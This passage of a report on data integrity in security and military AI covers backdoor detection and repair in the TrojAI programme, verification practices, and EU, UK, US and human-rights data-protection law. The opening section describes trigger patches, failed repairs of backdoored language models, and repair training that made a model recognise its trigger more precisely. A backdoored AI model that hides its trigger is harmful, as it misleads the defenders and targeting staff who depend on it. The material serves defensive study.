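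Clean models can also have flaws that resemble backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe a model that learns to label buildings in aerial images. Schools in its training data often have a sports pitch and military bases rarely do, so the model may label a base with a pitch as a school. This flaw arises without an attacker, but an adversary who discovers it could exploit it by building a pitch on a base. Training the model to ignore pitches would not solve the problem, because the pitch in Minab did belong to a school.

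The testers assessed how serious such flaws are by looking for patches that would fool traffic-sign models with no planted backdoor. Large patches worked on nearly all of these models. Small patches were less reliable than planted triggers, which worked almost every time, so the two can still be told apart on average. In some rounds, the clean models that most detectors wrongly flagged had gone through more adversarial training, in which developers expose a model to deceptive inputs so that it learns to resist them. Adversarial training may therefore make a clean model look as if it has a backdoor, although the testers have not established the cause.

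Whether someone planted a weakness may matter less to a buyer than to researchers, because a model that a small patch can fool is dangerous either way. For the buyer, intent matters mainly in deciding whether to trust the supplier again.

### Removing a backdoor

TrojAI also tested whether a team could repair a backdoored model. It scored each repair by a measure called fidelity:

$$F = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0} \times \frac{u_1}{u_0}$$

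Here $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the model's scores on ordinary tasks. A perfect repair gets 1, while a repair that destroys the model gets close to 0, even if it also removes the backdoor.

The results for street-sign classifiers were good. One method, which corrects the model's internal values as it processes each picture, cut the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on clean pictures at 96%. The method was trained on other models with known backdoors, which a real defender may not have.

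Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on the leaderboard scored 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66% of the time after its repairs. Even that score overstates how well the entry repaired models, because the test included clean models and teams earned credit for not damaging them. Another entry reduced the attack success rate to 40.5%, the lowest on the list, but its models then scored 25% on a general knowledge test with four answers per question, no better than guessing.

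Repair can also give false confidence. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which training meant to remove a backdoor sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. They conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem and that a defender cannot be sure a repaired model is clean. They note that discarding an expensive model is often impractical. Discarding is still safer than repair for a model that helps to choose targets.

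The programme did not cover speech, advanced reasoning models, AI agents or language models above 7 billion parameters, so it left out much of what armed forces are now introducing. Reese and colleagues recommend combining model inspection with checks on data, suppliers and live behaviour, and having a dedicated team attack each critical system before release.

### Comparing independent sources

When a model works correctly but its input data is wrong, the best check is to compare the data with another source that an adversary would have to deceive separately. For example, a radar satellite can look for a ship without relying on the position the ship broadcasts. Inspecting the model would not reveal this kind of error.

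The NSA applies the same idea to training data and suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This makes an attack harder for someone with one site, but the Pravda network has about 150. The filters for planted documents and the detectors for false ship positions share this weakness because they also look for agreement. Software should therefore count origins instead of copies, which is possible only if the provenance log records the origins.

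A second source takes time to collect, and someone has to resolve any disagreements between the sources. An agency that waits for a new satellite image may lose track of a missile launcher that moves within hours. The delay is easier to justify for a building, which will still be there the next day.

### Expiry dates on records

An expiry date makes a record invalid for certain uses until someone checks it again. How long it should last depends on how quickly the facts change. If a share $c$ of buildings changes use each year and the agency accepts that a share $\varepsilon$ of its records may be out of date, the longest safe period is:

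$$T = \frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}{\ln(1-c)}$$

With $c = 1\%$ and $\varepsilon = 2\%$, $T$ is about two years. After seven years without a check, almost 7% of the records would be wrong. These rates are only illustrations, and an agency would have to measure the real ones for each type of site.

With 10,000 buildings on file and a two-year limit between checks, analysts would have to check 5,000 a year, or about 14 a day. This is a lot, considering that the agencies needed more than a year to update several thousand North Korean targets. The agencies could set shorter limits for buildings near homes and schools and longer ones for isolated bunkers.

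The software also has to block the use of a record after its expiry date. The warnings about old Iranian records reportedly did not block their use, and commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. A block fails if an analyst renews the date without looking at a recent image, so the software should require new evidence for each renewal. An expiry date does not protect against a record that was false from the start.

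### Testing staff with corrupted inputs

Staff stop checking a system that is nearly always right. An agency can counter this by secretly adding false records and counting how many the staff catch. If 2 of every 100 real outputs are wrong, adding three false ones raises the error rate to almost 5%. An officer who checks 50 outputs will see two or three errors on average instead of one, and so has more reason to keep checking.

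The tests also measure how often staff catch errors, a figure most agencies lack. If staff catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the detection rate is 75%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. Comparing teams or screen designs with any precision would take several hundred planted errors.

Planting false records to test staff is dangerous in a live system, because a test record left in the system becomes corrupted data. Exercises are safer, although staff may be more alert during them than on an ordinary night shift. The tests also cover only the errors their designers thought of, so a team that learns to spot wrong coordinates may still miss a record whose coordinates are correct but belong to a school.

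### Fallback procedures

If staff no longer trust a system, they need another way to work. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that in October 2026, cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advised operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual procedures ready in case AI becomes unavailable. The guidance mainly covers managing the cost and limited supply of AI services. Staff notice when a service stops, but a system with corrupted data keeps producing answers, so an agency also has to decide in advance what evidence justifies switching it off and who may do so.

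The agencies also suggest spreading work across several AI providers. This helps during an outage, but models from different providers can repeat the same errors if they search the same corrupted database. An older copy of the data, with a log showing which entries have changed since, is a better backup.

Manual work is also much slower. Without its software, the US Army's targeting cell of about 20 people could not match the output of the 2003 cell of more than 2,000, and there would be no reserve of extra staff to call on. A realistic fallback plan therefore has to state which targets the cell would stop processing, and staff have to practise the manual method often enough to remember it.

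## Which data protection rules apply to security bodies

Several defences against bad data require an agency to hold more data, such as records from a second source, an older copy or a log of changes. When these contain information about people, the agency may keep them only if the law allows it. Which law applies depends on who processes the data and why. "Processing" means anything done with data, from recording it to deleting it.

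Suppose a camera at a petrol station near a port films a car, its number plate and the driver's face. The station's owner keeps the recording in case of theft. The police want it for a smuggling investigation, and an intelligence service wants to know whom the driver meets. If a foreign army is deployed in the country, it may want the recording too, to look for vehicles that keep passing its base. The main rules for each user depend on which country the user comes from:

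| User | EU country | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station owner | GDPR | UK GDPR | Mostly state law |
| Police | National law under the Law Enforcement Directive | Data Protection Act 2018, Part 3 | Fourth Amendment and state law; also the Privacy Act for federal agencies |
| Intelligence service | National law, plus EU law on what companies must do | Data Protection Act 2018, Part 4, and surveillance law | Fourth Amendment, surveillance law, and the Privacy Act with wide exemptions |
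| Army abroad | National law and the laws of war | UK GDPR with a defence exemption, and the laws of war | Pentagon rules, mainly protecting Americans, and the laws of war |

The European Convention on Human Rights also binds the public bodies in the EU and British columns, although lawyers dispute how far it applies to an army's actions abroad.

### The national security exclusion in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most processing by companies and public bodies, including the owner's recording. It does not cover authorities while they prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The Law Enforcement Directive requires each member state to pass its own law for that work, based on common rules. When the owner sends the police a copy, the GDPR governs the sending, and the national law under the directive governs what the police do with the copy. A border agency can fall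 under both, for example when it uses a file to decide on a visa and later searches the same file for a smuggler. EU bodies such as the border agency Frontex have separate rules.

Neither law covers activities outside the scope of EU law, and under the EU treaty, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". An intelligence service's own work therefore falls under national law. The GDPR also excludes what member states do under the EU's common foreign and defence policy. Some countries fill part of the gap themselves. Dutch law extends the GDPR's rules to the armed forces, but the defence minister can suspend those rules for a deployment.

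It is often unclear whether a case concerns national security, which the treaty leaves to member states, or public security, which EU law covers. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, show that the EU's Court of Justice defines both by threats to the basic interests of society, and that terrorism falls under both. The court distinguishes them partly by timing. A threat to national security must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, whereas public security faces a general and permanent risk of disturbances. That test is little help when a police officer and an intelligence officer investigate a driver together.

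### The 2020 rulings on company data

EU law can still apply when a government invokes national security. The Court of Justice confirmed this in two judgments on 6 October 2020, rejecting governments' arguments that invoking national security was enough to exclude EU law. *Privacy International* concerned British rules that made telecommunications companies pass data to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies store data in case the authorities needed it later. The data showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

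The court's reasoning starts with the company. EU law on electronic privacy regulates how telecommunications companies handle their customers' data. A national law that orders a company to store or hand over that data also regulates the company's handling of it, so it must comply with EU law even if its purpose is national security. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) sets out what governments may still order:

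| Order to companies | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Pass everyone's traffic and location data to the intelligence services | No |
| Store everyone's traffic and location data as a general precaution | No |
| Store it during a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable | Yes, for a limited but extendable period, with binding review by a court or independent body |
| Store the data of certain groups or areas | Yes, for a limited period and on objective, non-discriminatory grounds |
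| Collect someone's data in real time | Yes, if there is a valid reason to suspect involvement in terrorism, normally with prior review |
| Store everyone's internet (IP) addresses | Yes, for a limited period |
| Store customers' identity details | Yes, with no set time limit |

The judgments also allow a government to have software analyse the traffic and location data of all users during a serious threat of this kind, but the government must show that the threat exists and submit to review. Prosecutors can lose a case when the rules are broken, because criminal courts must disregard evidence from unlawful general data storage if the suspects cannot comment on it effectively.

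The table does not apply directly to the petrol station, which is not a telecommunications company. But the court reasoned similarly about the GDPR, which allows national laws to restrict people's rights for security reasons, and concluded that the GDPR covers processing by private parties for those reasons. A law that forces the station's owner to send recordings to an intelligence service must therefore respect the GDPR's limits on such restrictions.

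It is less clear whether EU data protection law still applies once the service has its copy. Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that it does if, for example, a private company or the police first collected the data. That would cover much of what intelligence services hold. The 2020 judgments support a narrower reading, since they leave measures largely to national law when a state carries them out itself without imposing duties on telecommunications companies.

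Because of this focus on companies, a government that orders a phone company to store call records must comply with EU law, but one that uses spyware such as Pegasus to read everything on a phone may not have to, since it gives no order to a telecommunications company. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou propose that EU law should instead apply according to whose data is affected. The driver would then have the same basic protection whether the owner, the police or an intelligence service held the recording. But governments would certainly cite the treaty's wording on national security against such a change.

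### The AI Act and pending changes to the GDPR

Governments secured a broader exclusion in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems. The act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively" for the armed forces, defence or national security, whoever does the work. Private contractors are therefore exempt too, whereas in the 2020 judgments EU law applied because a company was involved. *Recital 24*, part of the act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for military uses.

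Vogiatzoglou thinks the exclusion contradicts the 2020 judgments, but its practical effect may be smaller than it looks because of the word "exclusively". If a company sells the same face search software to an intelligence service and the police, the police version must comply with the act. The supplier then has to build two versions or one that complies. The exclusion also does not change data protection law, so if the GDPR covers a recording, it still does when an exempt AI system analyses it.

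Most of the act's requirements for the police do not apply yet. Its first bans, which include limits on live face recognition by police in public places, have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). But a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including many used in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as reported in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In December 2026, a police force can therefore use high-risk software without having to meet the act's specific requirements for such systems, although the Law Enforcement Directive still applies.

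The GDPR has not changed yet. Member states agreed their position on proposed amendments on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. Their position would keep the definition of personal data but add a rule on when someone is still identifiable after a code has replaced their name. It would also allow some use of sensitive data to develop AI, with safeguards, and give organisations more time to report data breaches, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. In late November, negotiators were still waiting for the European Parliament's position (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026)).

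### Britain's separate regimes

Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its Data Protection Act 2018 has one set of rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies (Part 3) and another for MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ (Part 4). An intelligence officer who searches the petrol station's recording is therefore bound by a data protection statute. EU law does not guarantee this. The armed forces fall under the general rules, with exemptions for national security and defence.

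Part 4 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 weakens its own protection by allowing the intelligence services to set aside many of its duties when national security requires it. A minister can certify that an exemption is necessary, and the certificate counts as conclusive evidence unless someone successfully challenges it before a tribunal. Surveillance powers have separate rules, mainly in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which a judicial commissioner must normally approve a minister's warrant.

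The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it easier for the police and intelligence services to work on the same data. It lets a minister place a joint operation under Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018, so that both follow the intelligence rules. This avoids applying two sets of rules to one database, but it also means a police officer's search of a recording can come under the looser intelligence rules even though neither the recording nor the search has changed. Most of the act's data protection changes have applied since February 2026.

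### European human rights law and bulk interception

The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. Article 8 protects private life, and a state that interferes with it must have a legal basis and show that the interference is necessary and proportionate. The Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection* summarises the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, under which storing information about someone's private life is an interference even if nobody uses it. The law must be clear enough for people to know when the authorities may watch them secretly. Supervision by a judge is preferable, but approval by a judge who does not check the facts does not satisfy the Convention. Safeguards are even more necessary for live face recognition.

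These rules developed mostly in cases about known suspects. They fit bulk interception badly, because an agency that copies much of the traffic on an undersea cable does not have a suspect or an offence to name in advance. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which its Grand Chamber decided in May 2021, the judges accepted that states may use bulk interception against serious threats. But they required safeguards from start to finish, and divided the process into four stages:

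1. The agency intercepts the communications and stores them briefly.
2. Software searches them for selectors, such as an email address.
3. Analysts examine what the software has selected.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them or shares them.

The interference with privacy grows at each stage, and so does the importance of safeguards. An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, and others must supervise it and review it afterwards. The old British system failed in three ways: a minister, not an independent body, authorised the interception, the warrant applications did not describe the types of selectors, and selectors linked to particular people needed no prior approval. Britain had already replaced that system by the time of the judgment.

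On the same day, in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, the court found different faults in the Swedish system. Sweden had independent authorisation, but it lacked a clear rule on deleting some of the material, did not require its agency to consider privacy before sharing material with foreign partners, and had no effective review afterwards. Privacy checks before sharing matter for combined military pictures because a partner may keep a record long after the agency that collected it has deleted or corrected it.

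The European Court of Human Rights allows bulk interception, while the EU Court of Justice forbids companies to pass everyone's data to intelligence services. The rulings seem to conflict partly because they concern different acts. The EU court considered what governments may order companies to do, while the human rights court considered the whole operation, including what the agency does itself. An EU government has to satisfy both courts if it needs a company's help, but perhaps only the human rights court if its agency works alone.

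A second treaty, Convention 108, deals specifically with data protection. The 1981 version lets a state exclude whole types of processing, such as its intelligence files. The revised version, Convention 108+, removes that option. It still permits exceptions for national security, but they must be necessary and proportionate, and an independent body must be able to review the processing effectively. The revision needs 38 ratifications to take effect and had not reached that number by late 2025, but Part 4 of the British act largely follows the revised text.

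### The Privacy Act and the Fourth Amendment

The United States has no general federal data protection law for companies, so the petrol station's duties depend mainly on the state it is in. The Privacy Act of 1974 applies to federal agencies but not to state or city police. It protects US citizens and permanent residents, and most of its duties apply only if an agency retrieves records by a person's name or another personal identifier. Those duties therefore cover a file under the driver's name but may not cover an archive of recordings sorted by date. The CIA and federal law enforcement agencies can exempt many of their files, and other agencies can exempt classified material.

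The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and applies to police at every level. Filming a car on a public road is not usually a search, but following someone for long enough can be. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of a person's phone location history from the phone company. The ruling expressly did not cover collection for national security. In 1990, the court held that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by US agents. A foreign driver whom the US Army films abroad can therefore expect little protection from the amendment.

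### Foreign intelligence surveillance after June 2026

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 covers much of the spying that takes place on US soil. Under its traditional rules, the government must show a special court probable cause to believe that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed this step for foreigners abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the court instead approved the programme's rules for up to a year at a time. The government could then order US companies to hand over a target's messages. Section 702 does not cover the petrol station's recording, but it could cover the driver's emails if the driver is a foreigner outside the United States with an American email account. Executive Order 12333, a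 presidential order from 1981, covers much of the spying that takes place abroad.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they run out, and that the court reportedly approved the latest one-year programme in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the programme's end date as 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate before then would have a weak case, because the transition rules expressly preserve their duties and their protection from lawsuits.

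If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target it now surveils under Section 702. The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. Many would probably not qualify for an order, because a foreigner can have useful information without being an agent of a foreign power. In early December, Congress was still considering whether to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

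The main dispute is over Americans who communicate with the targets. The FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant. Supporters of a warrant requirement argue that the Fourth Amendment should protect those messages even if the agencies collected them while watching someone else. Stewart Baker, a former chief lawyer of the National Security Agency, replies in KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) that the government should not need separate permission to look at information it already holds lawfully.

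The number of these FBI searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The government's report describes this 34% rise as slight. Opponents of a warrant requirement can cite the long decline as evidence that internal controls can work without one, while supporters can argue that judges would have far fewer requests to consider than in 2022. The proposed warrant rules would not help foreigners, because they cover only searches for Americans' data.

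### Armies abroad and the laws of war

When an army uses the petrol station's recording during a war, the laws of war apply. They were written mainly to limit violence and protect its victims, and they contain few rules about personal data. The Geneva Conventions cover information about prisoners, for example, but not how long an army may store an image of a passing driver's face. The closest thing to a data quality rule is the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target before an attack. UN investigators found that the United States had breached this duty at Minab.

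States and lawyers disagree about whether human rights duties fill the gap. On one view, the laws of war displace human rights law in armed conflict because they are made specifically for it. The United States has also long maintained that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which protects privacy, does not bind it outside its own territory. The International Court of Justice disagreed in its advisory opinions of 1996 and 2004, finding that human rights treaties continue to apply in war and can bind a state acting abroad. When the two bodies of law conflict, the more specific rule guides the result.

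The argument that the laws of war displace data protection law is strongest where they have a detailed rule, as they do on who may be attacked. It is weaker for data because the laws of war usually have no rule on it. Defenders of displacement can answer that states left armies free on purpose, since no army can tell the people it watches that it holds their data, or let them inspect it. But data protection laws already allow exceptions for such cases, so this objection is a reason to exempt armies from particular duties, not from all of them.

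For European armies, the European Convention applies only if the person is within the state's "jurisdiction". In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's duties extended to Iraqis killed in British security operations in Basra, where Britain had taken over some functions of government. In 2021 it held that Russia did not have jurisdiction over the active fighting during its 2008 war with Georgia, because nobody controls an area in the chaos of battle. But in July 2025 it found that Russia did have jurisdiction over people affected by its planned attacks in Ukraine. None of the three judgments depended on a question about data, so they show when the convention can apply in war but not how it requires armies to handle their files.

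A closer case is *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), in which two people living abroad complained that British agencies might have intercepted their messages. The court held that the convention applied because any interference would have taken place in Britain, where the agencies would have intercepted and searched the messages. By the same reasoning, the convention may protect the driver's privacy if an army sends the petrol station's recording to analysts at home, even if the driver has never left the war zone. It is harder to say what applies if the analysts work at a base abroad.

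A state can also suspend part of its duties under Article 8 during a war or other emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It is doubtful whether a government could use this power for a distant operation that poses no such threat at home.

The rules can change again after the fighting. If the army gives the recording to police at home, and they use it to investigate the driver for a crime, ordinary law enforcement rules apply to that use. The police are then responsible for the accuracy of a record that soldiers made under different rules, possibly without noting who supplied it or whether the camera's clock was right.

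## What the duties require when data is collected for situational awareness

Suppose the police in an EU city are preparing for a football final with 60,000 spectators. Their control room will combine 200 cameras, number plate readers on the access roads and public social media posts. Its software will show incidents and suspicious vehicles on one map. The commander wants early warning of fights, dangerous crowding and a possible attack on the visiting fans. The Law Enforcement Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs this work through national law. Its preamble mentions police activities at major sporting events.

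The directive's duties exist to prevent misuse of people's data, but several also protect the police from bad data by requiring someone to document each record's source, purpose and reliability.

### Legal basis and purpose limitation

Before the police switch the system on, a national law must permit the processing and specify at least its objectives, its purposes and the personal data involved. The processing must also be necessary for a police task. Ticket conditions in which spectators agree to police filming can't replace that law because, under the preamble, consent is not a legal ground where the authorities can order people to comply.

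Purpose limitation restricts an agency's use of personal data for purposes other than the one for which it collected the data. If the control room records number plates to find vehicles linked to a planned attack, a detective may later want the same records to investigate a series of burglaries. Although both are police work, the police still need legal authority for the new use, and that use must be necessary and proportionate. If the city wants the records to plan its car parks, a law must allow that too, and the GDPR then applies.

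The rule also discourages people from using a record for something it cannot support. A plate reader that misreads one plate in 50 is accurate enough to estimate how many cars came from another city, but not to place a particular driver near a burglary. Under the directive, too, accuracy depends on the purpose of the data.

### The German ruling on linked police data

A control room is useful because it links separate sources, and in Germany the linking itself needs a justification. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police analyse stored data automatically to prevent serious crimes (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). Police in Hesse used the hessenDATA platform thousands of times a year, while Hamburg had not yet used its power. Reuters' *German police use of software to fight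 crime unlawful, court says* (2023) names Palantir as the software's supplier.

The state governments argued that the police face growing amounts of data in many formats, and that ordinary searches rarely reveal terrorism or organised crime in time. The judges largely agreed, accepting that the analysis served a legitimate aim and that no milder method would work equally well, but they objected to how little the laws required before the police could use it.

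Under the ruling, an authority may generally reuse data as a lead if it is doing the same task and protecting the same interests as when it collected the data. For a new purpose, the judges ask whether the authority could lawfully collect the data again for that purpose. The detective in the burglary case would therefore need a specific basis for investigating crimes about as serious as the one that justified the plate readers.

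Purpose limitation may not be enough when software produces new knowledge. By connecting a number plate, some posts and an old witness statement, a program can build a nearly full profile of someone no officer has investigated. The Federal Constitutional Court treats such an analysis as a separate interference with that person's rights. The interference is more serious if the method has a higher margin of error, is more likely to discriminate or produces links that are hard to retrace. Unreliable data therefore makes an analysis not only less useful but also harder to justify legally.

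The police may use broad methods only when there is an "identifiable danger" to something especially important, such as life or liberty. Roughly, this means that facts point to a foreseeable kind of harm and to particular people. The two laws required less than this. They hardly limited the data the police could use, and their wording would have allowed self-learning systems and predictions of who is dangerous. The judges assessed what the laws permitted, so the states could not defend them by arguing that the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist.

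In a German control room, a credible report that certain people plan to drive a van into the visiting fans could meet this threshold, but the general experience that finals attract violence would not. Purpose limitation may be enough for a map that only identifies dangerous places and produces no information about individuals. Legislators can therefore either narrow the data and methods or require a more definite danger. Hamburg's provision was void, while Hesse could keep using its own until September 2023 at the latest. Until then, Hesse had to justify each analysis in writing and exclude data from phone tapping or informants.

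### Necessity and minimisation

The data must be adequate, relevant and not excessive. The control room could search public posts for threats, weapons and meeting points instead of copying the profiles of everyone who mentions the match. It could check number plates against a list of wanted vehicles and quickly delete the plates that do not match. Most cameras could show whole stands, with operators zooming in on faces only after an incident.

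The word "adequate" also sets a lower limit on how much data to store. Nobody can check a number plate stored without its time, place and picture. If the plate reader has misread a B as an 8, the picture is the only way to find out.

Posts can reveal political opinions or religion, and face recognition uses biometric data. The police may process such data only with safeguards and where strictly necessary, which is a higher bar than ordinary necessity. At least one of three conditions must also be met: a law authorises the processing, someone's vital interests require it, or the person concerned has obviously made the data public. A fan's own public post about a political party would meet the last condition, but a stranger's post about that fan would not. Even with the fan's own post, the police would have to explain why they need to know the fan's politics.

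A narrow search also gives outsiders fewer ways to mislead the control room. Anyone can post that there is a bomb at Gate 4, and a program that collects every mention of the stadium will collect each copy of the claim.

### Suspects, witnesses and victims

The police must distinguish clearly, where applicable and as far as possible, between different categories of people. The directive gives a list of examples, which the control room could apply as follows:

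| Person in the control room's records | Category |
|---|---|
| A man whom messages and a tip link to a planned attack | Person under serious suspicion |
| A man with a conviction for violence at an earlier match | Convicted person |
| A fan with burns from a flare | Victim |
| A woman who filmed the flare | Possible witness |
| A friend who often phones the suspect | Contact or associate |
| The other spectators | None of the examples |

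Software that looks for connections often mistakes closeness to a suspect or an incident for involvement, and these labels prevent that error. Without them, such a program will rank the woman who filmed the flare highly, because she stood near the suspect, her phone number is in the incident file, and she rang the police twice. The label shows why she is in the file. Lavender's developers reportedly failed to make a similar distinction when they trained it on people who had ties to Hamas but did not fight.

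A label can also be wrong or out of date. A witness may become a suspect, and an appeal court may overturn a conviction. The control room should record who assigned each label, when and on what evidence. Sometimes no single label fits. If two men hit each other, for example, each may be both a suspect and a victim. *The Law Enforcement Directive*, a paper on the directive's conceptual problems, finds that these categories are ambiguous in practice, as is the distinction between facts and opinions.

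In November 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Policejní prezidium*, a case about fingerprints and DNA samples that Czech police had taken. It accepted that a national law may treat accused people and suspects alike if the law's purposes do not require a distinction, but the police must still keep to what is strictly necessary. The judgment does not support treating witnesses or bystanders in the same way.

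### Facts and personal assessments

The directive requires the police to separate facts from personal assessments as far as possible. For example, a camera image may show a white van beside Gate 4 at 14:05, while an officer notes that the driver "is inspecting the entrance". The image and the officer's interpretation should be recorded in separate fields, with the officer's name beside the interpretation. Otherwise, another force may read the note as something the camera recorded.

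Software makes it harder to separate facts from personal assessments. A program infers a plate reading from an image, and a risk score of 87 is a judgement about a person, but both look like facts. The directive does not specify whether a program's output counts as a personal assessment. A control room can avoid the problem by storing the image, the reading and the score separately, with the program's version and the confidence score for each result.

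According to the preamble, however, the accuracy requirement for witness statements covers the fact that someone made the statement, not whether it is true. If the woman says the van was grey, the police may keep her statement as she gave it, provided the file presents it as hers. Changing "grey" to "white" to match the camera would make the record less accurate, because she never said the van was white.

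For other data, the police must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccuracies without delay. Before the match, the control room could check the camera clocks and download the latest list of stolen vehicles. If it used last month's list, officers might stop an owner who had already got the car back. Officers should also compare a plate reading with its picture before stopping anyone.

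### Checks before sharing

If the control room sends the van's number plate to police in a neighbouring country, it must, as far as practicable, first check the data and add what the recipients need to judge its accuracy, completeness, reliability and age. A useful message would include the picture, the time, the name of the camera and a note that nobody has identified the driver. If the suspicion comes from one anonymous post, the message should also include that fact, so that the recipients don't count a later report based on the same post as confirmation.

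An hour later, a technician finds that the camera's clock was 12 minutes slow. The data must be corrected, erased or restricted, and the control room must notify the recipients without delay. It can notify them only if it knows who received the message, so a duty to correct errors also requires a record of distribution.

This is one of the closest matches between data protection and data integrity, because it covers copies as well as the original. In Minab, a correct remark about the school never reached the targeting database. But the Minab record described a building, not a person, so an agency that fully complies with the directive may still have no comparable legal duty for its maps and target lists.

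### Impact assessment, security and logs

The police must carry out an impact assessment before they start using new technology that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The assessment must describe the processing, the risks to people and the measures against those risks. If a high risk would remain, the police must consult the data protection authority, which has up to six weeks to give written advice and can take another month. The organisers of the final should therefore finish the assessment at least ten or eleven weeks before the match.

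A good assessment can also test the data. The police could drive vehicles with known plates past the readers at night and in rain, or publish a few harmless test posts to see how the software handles them. The directive does not require such tests, but an assessment that only describes the system on paper may miss the faults they would reveal.

The security duties are closer to ordinary integrity controls. According to EU Monitor's summary, the directive requires protection against unauthorised input, changes and deletion. The police must also be able to establish who entered which personal data and when, and to restore the system after a failure.

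Logs must cover collection, changes, consultation, disclosure, combination and deletion. When someone views or shares a record, the log must make it possible to establish why and when they did so and, as far as possible, who they were. If an officer changes the van owner's label from "caterer" to "suspect", a supervisor can trace the change. Some governments could give systems set up before May 2016 more time to meet this duty, but the last possible extension ended on 6 May 2026.

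Logs are only useful if an intruder cannot rewrite them, so the hash chains that protect provenance logs would help here too. The logs record a lawful officer's mistake and an intruder's change in the same way, so someone still has to read them.

### Automated decisions and the passenger data ruling

The directive prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect that person, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Software in the control room may therefore mark the white van on the map, but an officer should decide whether to arrest the driver. A short wait at a barrier is probably not a significant effect, but automatic exclusion from the stadium might be.

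The most detailed European ruling on such systems concerns air travel. EU rules require airlines to send passenger records to a national unit, which automatically compares them with databases and risk criteria. In June 2022, the Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on a Belgian challenge to this system. In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people flagged by the software were found on individual review to be false matches. If the control room's software were equally inaccurate and flagged 60 vehicles, at least 50 would be false matches.

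The judges did not reject the system because of this error rate. They reasoned that it had already helped to identify some dangerous passengers, and that its suitability depended mainly on the human review. Staff must therefore use objective criteria to check each match, and must document the process. They may not pass on a match that gives no reasonable grounds for suspicion or that appears discriminatory. The risk criteria must include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour, and the unit must review them regularly to reduce false matches.

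Critics consider this too lenient. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), from a network of digital rights groups, argues that the data collection should have failed the necessity test because it produces so many false matches. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) objects that the judgment doesn't specify how many false matches would be too many or address the difficulty of finding a few offenders among hundreds of millions of passengers.

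The tolerable error rate depends largely on what happens after a match. Five false matches in six may be acceptable if an official only looks at a file and closes it, but not if armed officers stop each car. Looking at the file still does some harm, because the official has examined innocent people's travel records. Because there is no numerical limit on errors, an agency also cannot know in advance whether its software is accurate enough.

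The ruling also restricts machine learning. The rules on passenger data require "pre-determined" criteria, which the CJEU interpreted as excluding self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The court added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program flagged someone, which would undermine both the human review and the passenger's right to go to court. This objection applies even to a model that developers train once, test and then leave unchanged, if nobody can explain its results.

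Fixed criteria also help protect data integrity. If the control room's software adjusted itself to each day's alerts, its own false matches could become training data, and an adversary could slowly shift the criteria by staging suspicious behaviour. Fixed criteria prevent both, but they become outdated, so the regular reviews matter. The ruling does not apply directly to a stadium, but a court assessing the control room's software could reason the same way.

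### Retention and the Europol order

After the final, the police must decide what to delete. The directive requires national law to provide time limits for deletion or for regular reviews of whether the police still need the data, but it doesn't specify a period. The control room could delete number plates that produced no match the same night, keep footage of the flare for the trial and review the suspect's file at fixed intervals.

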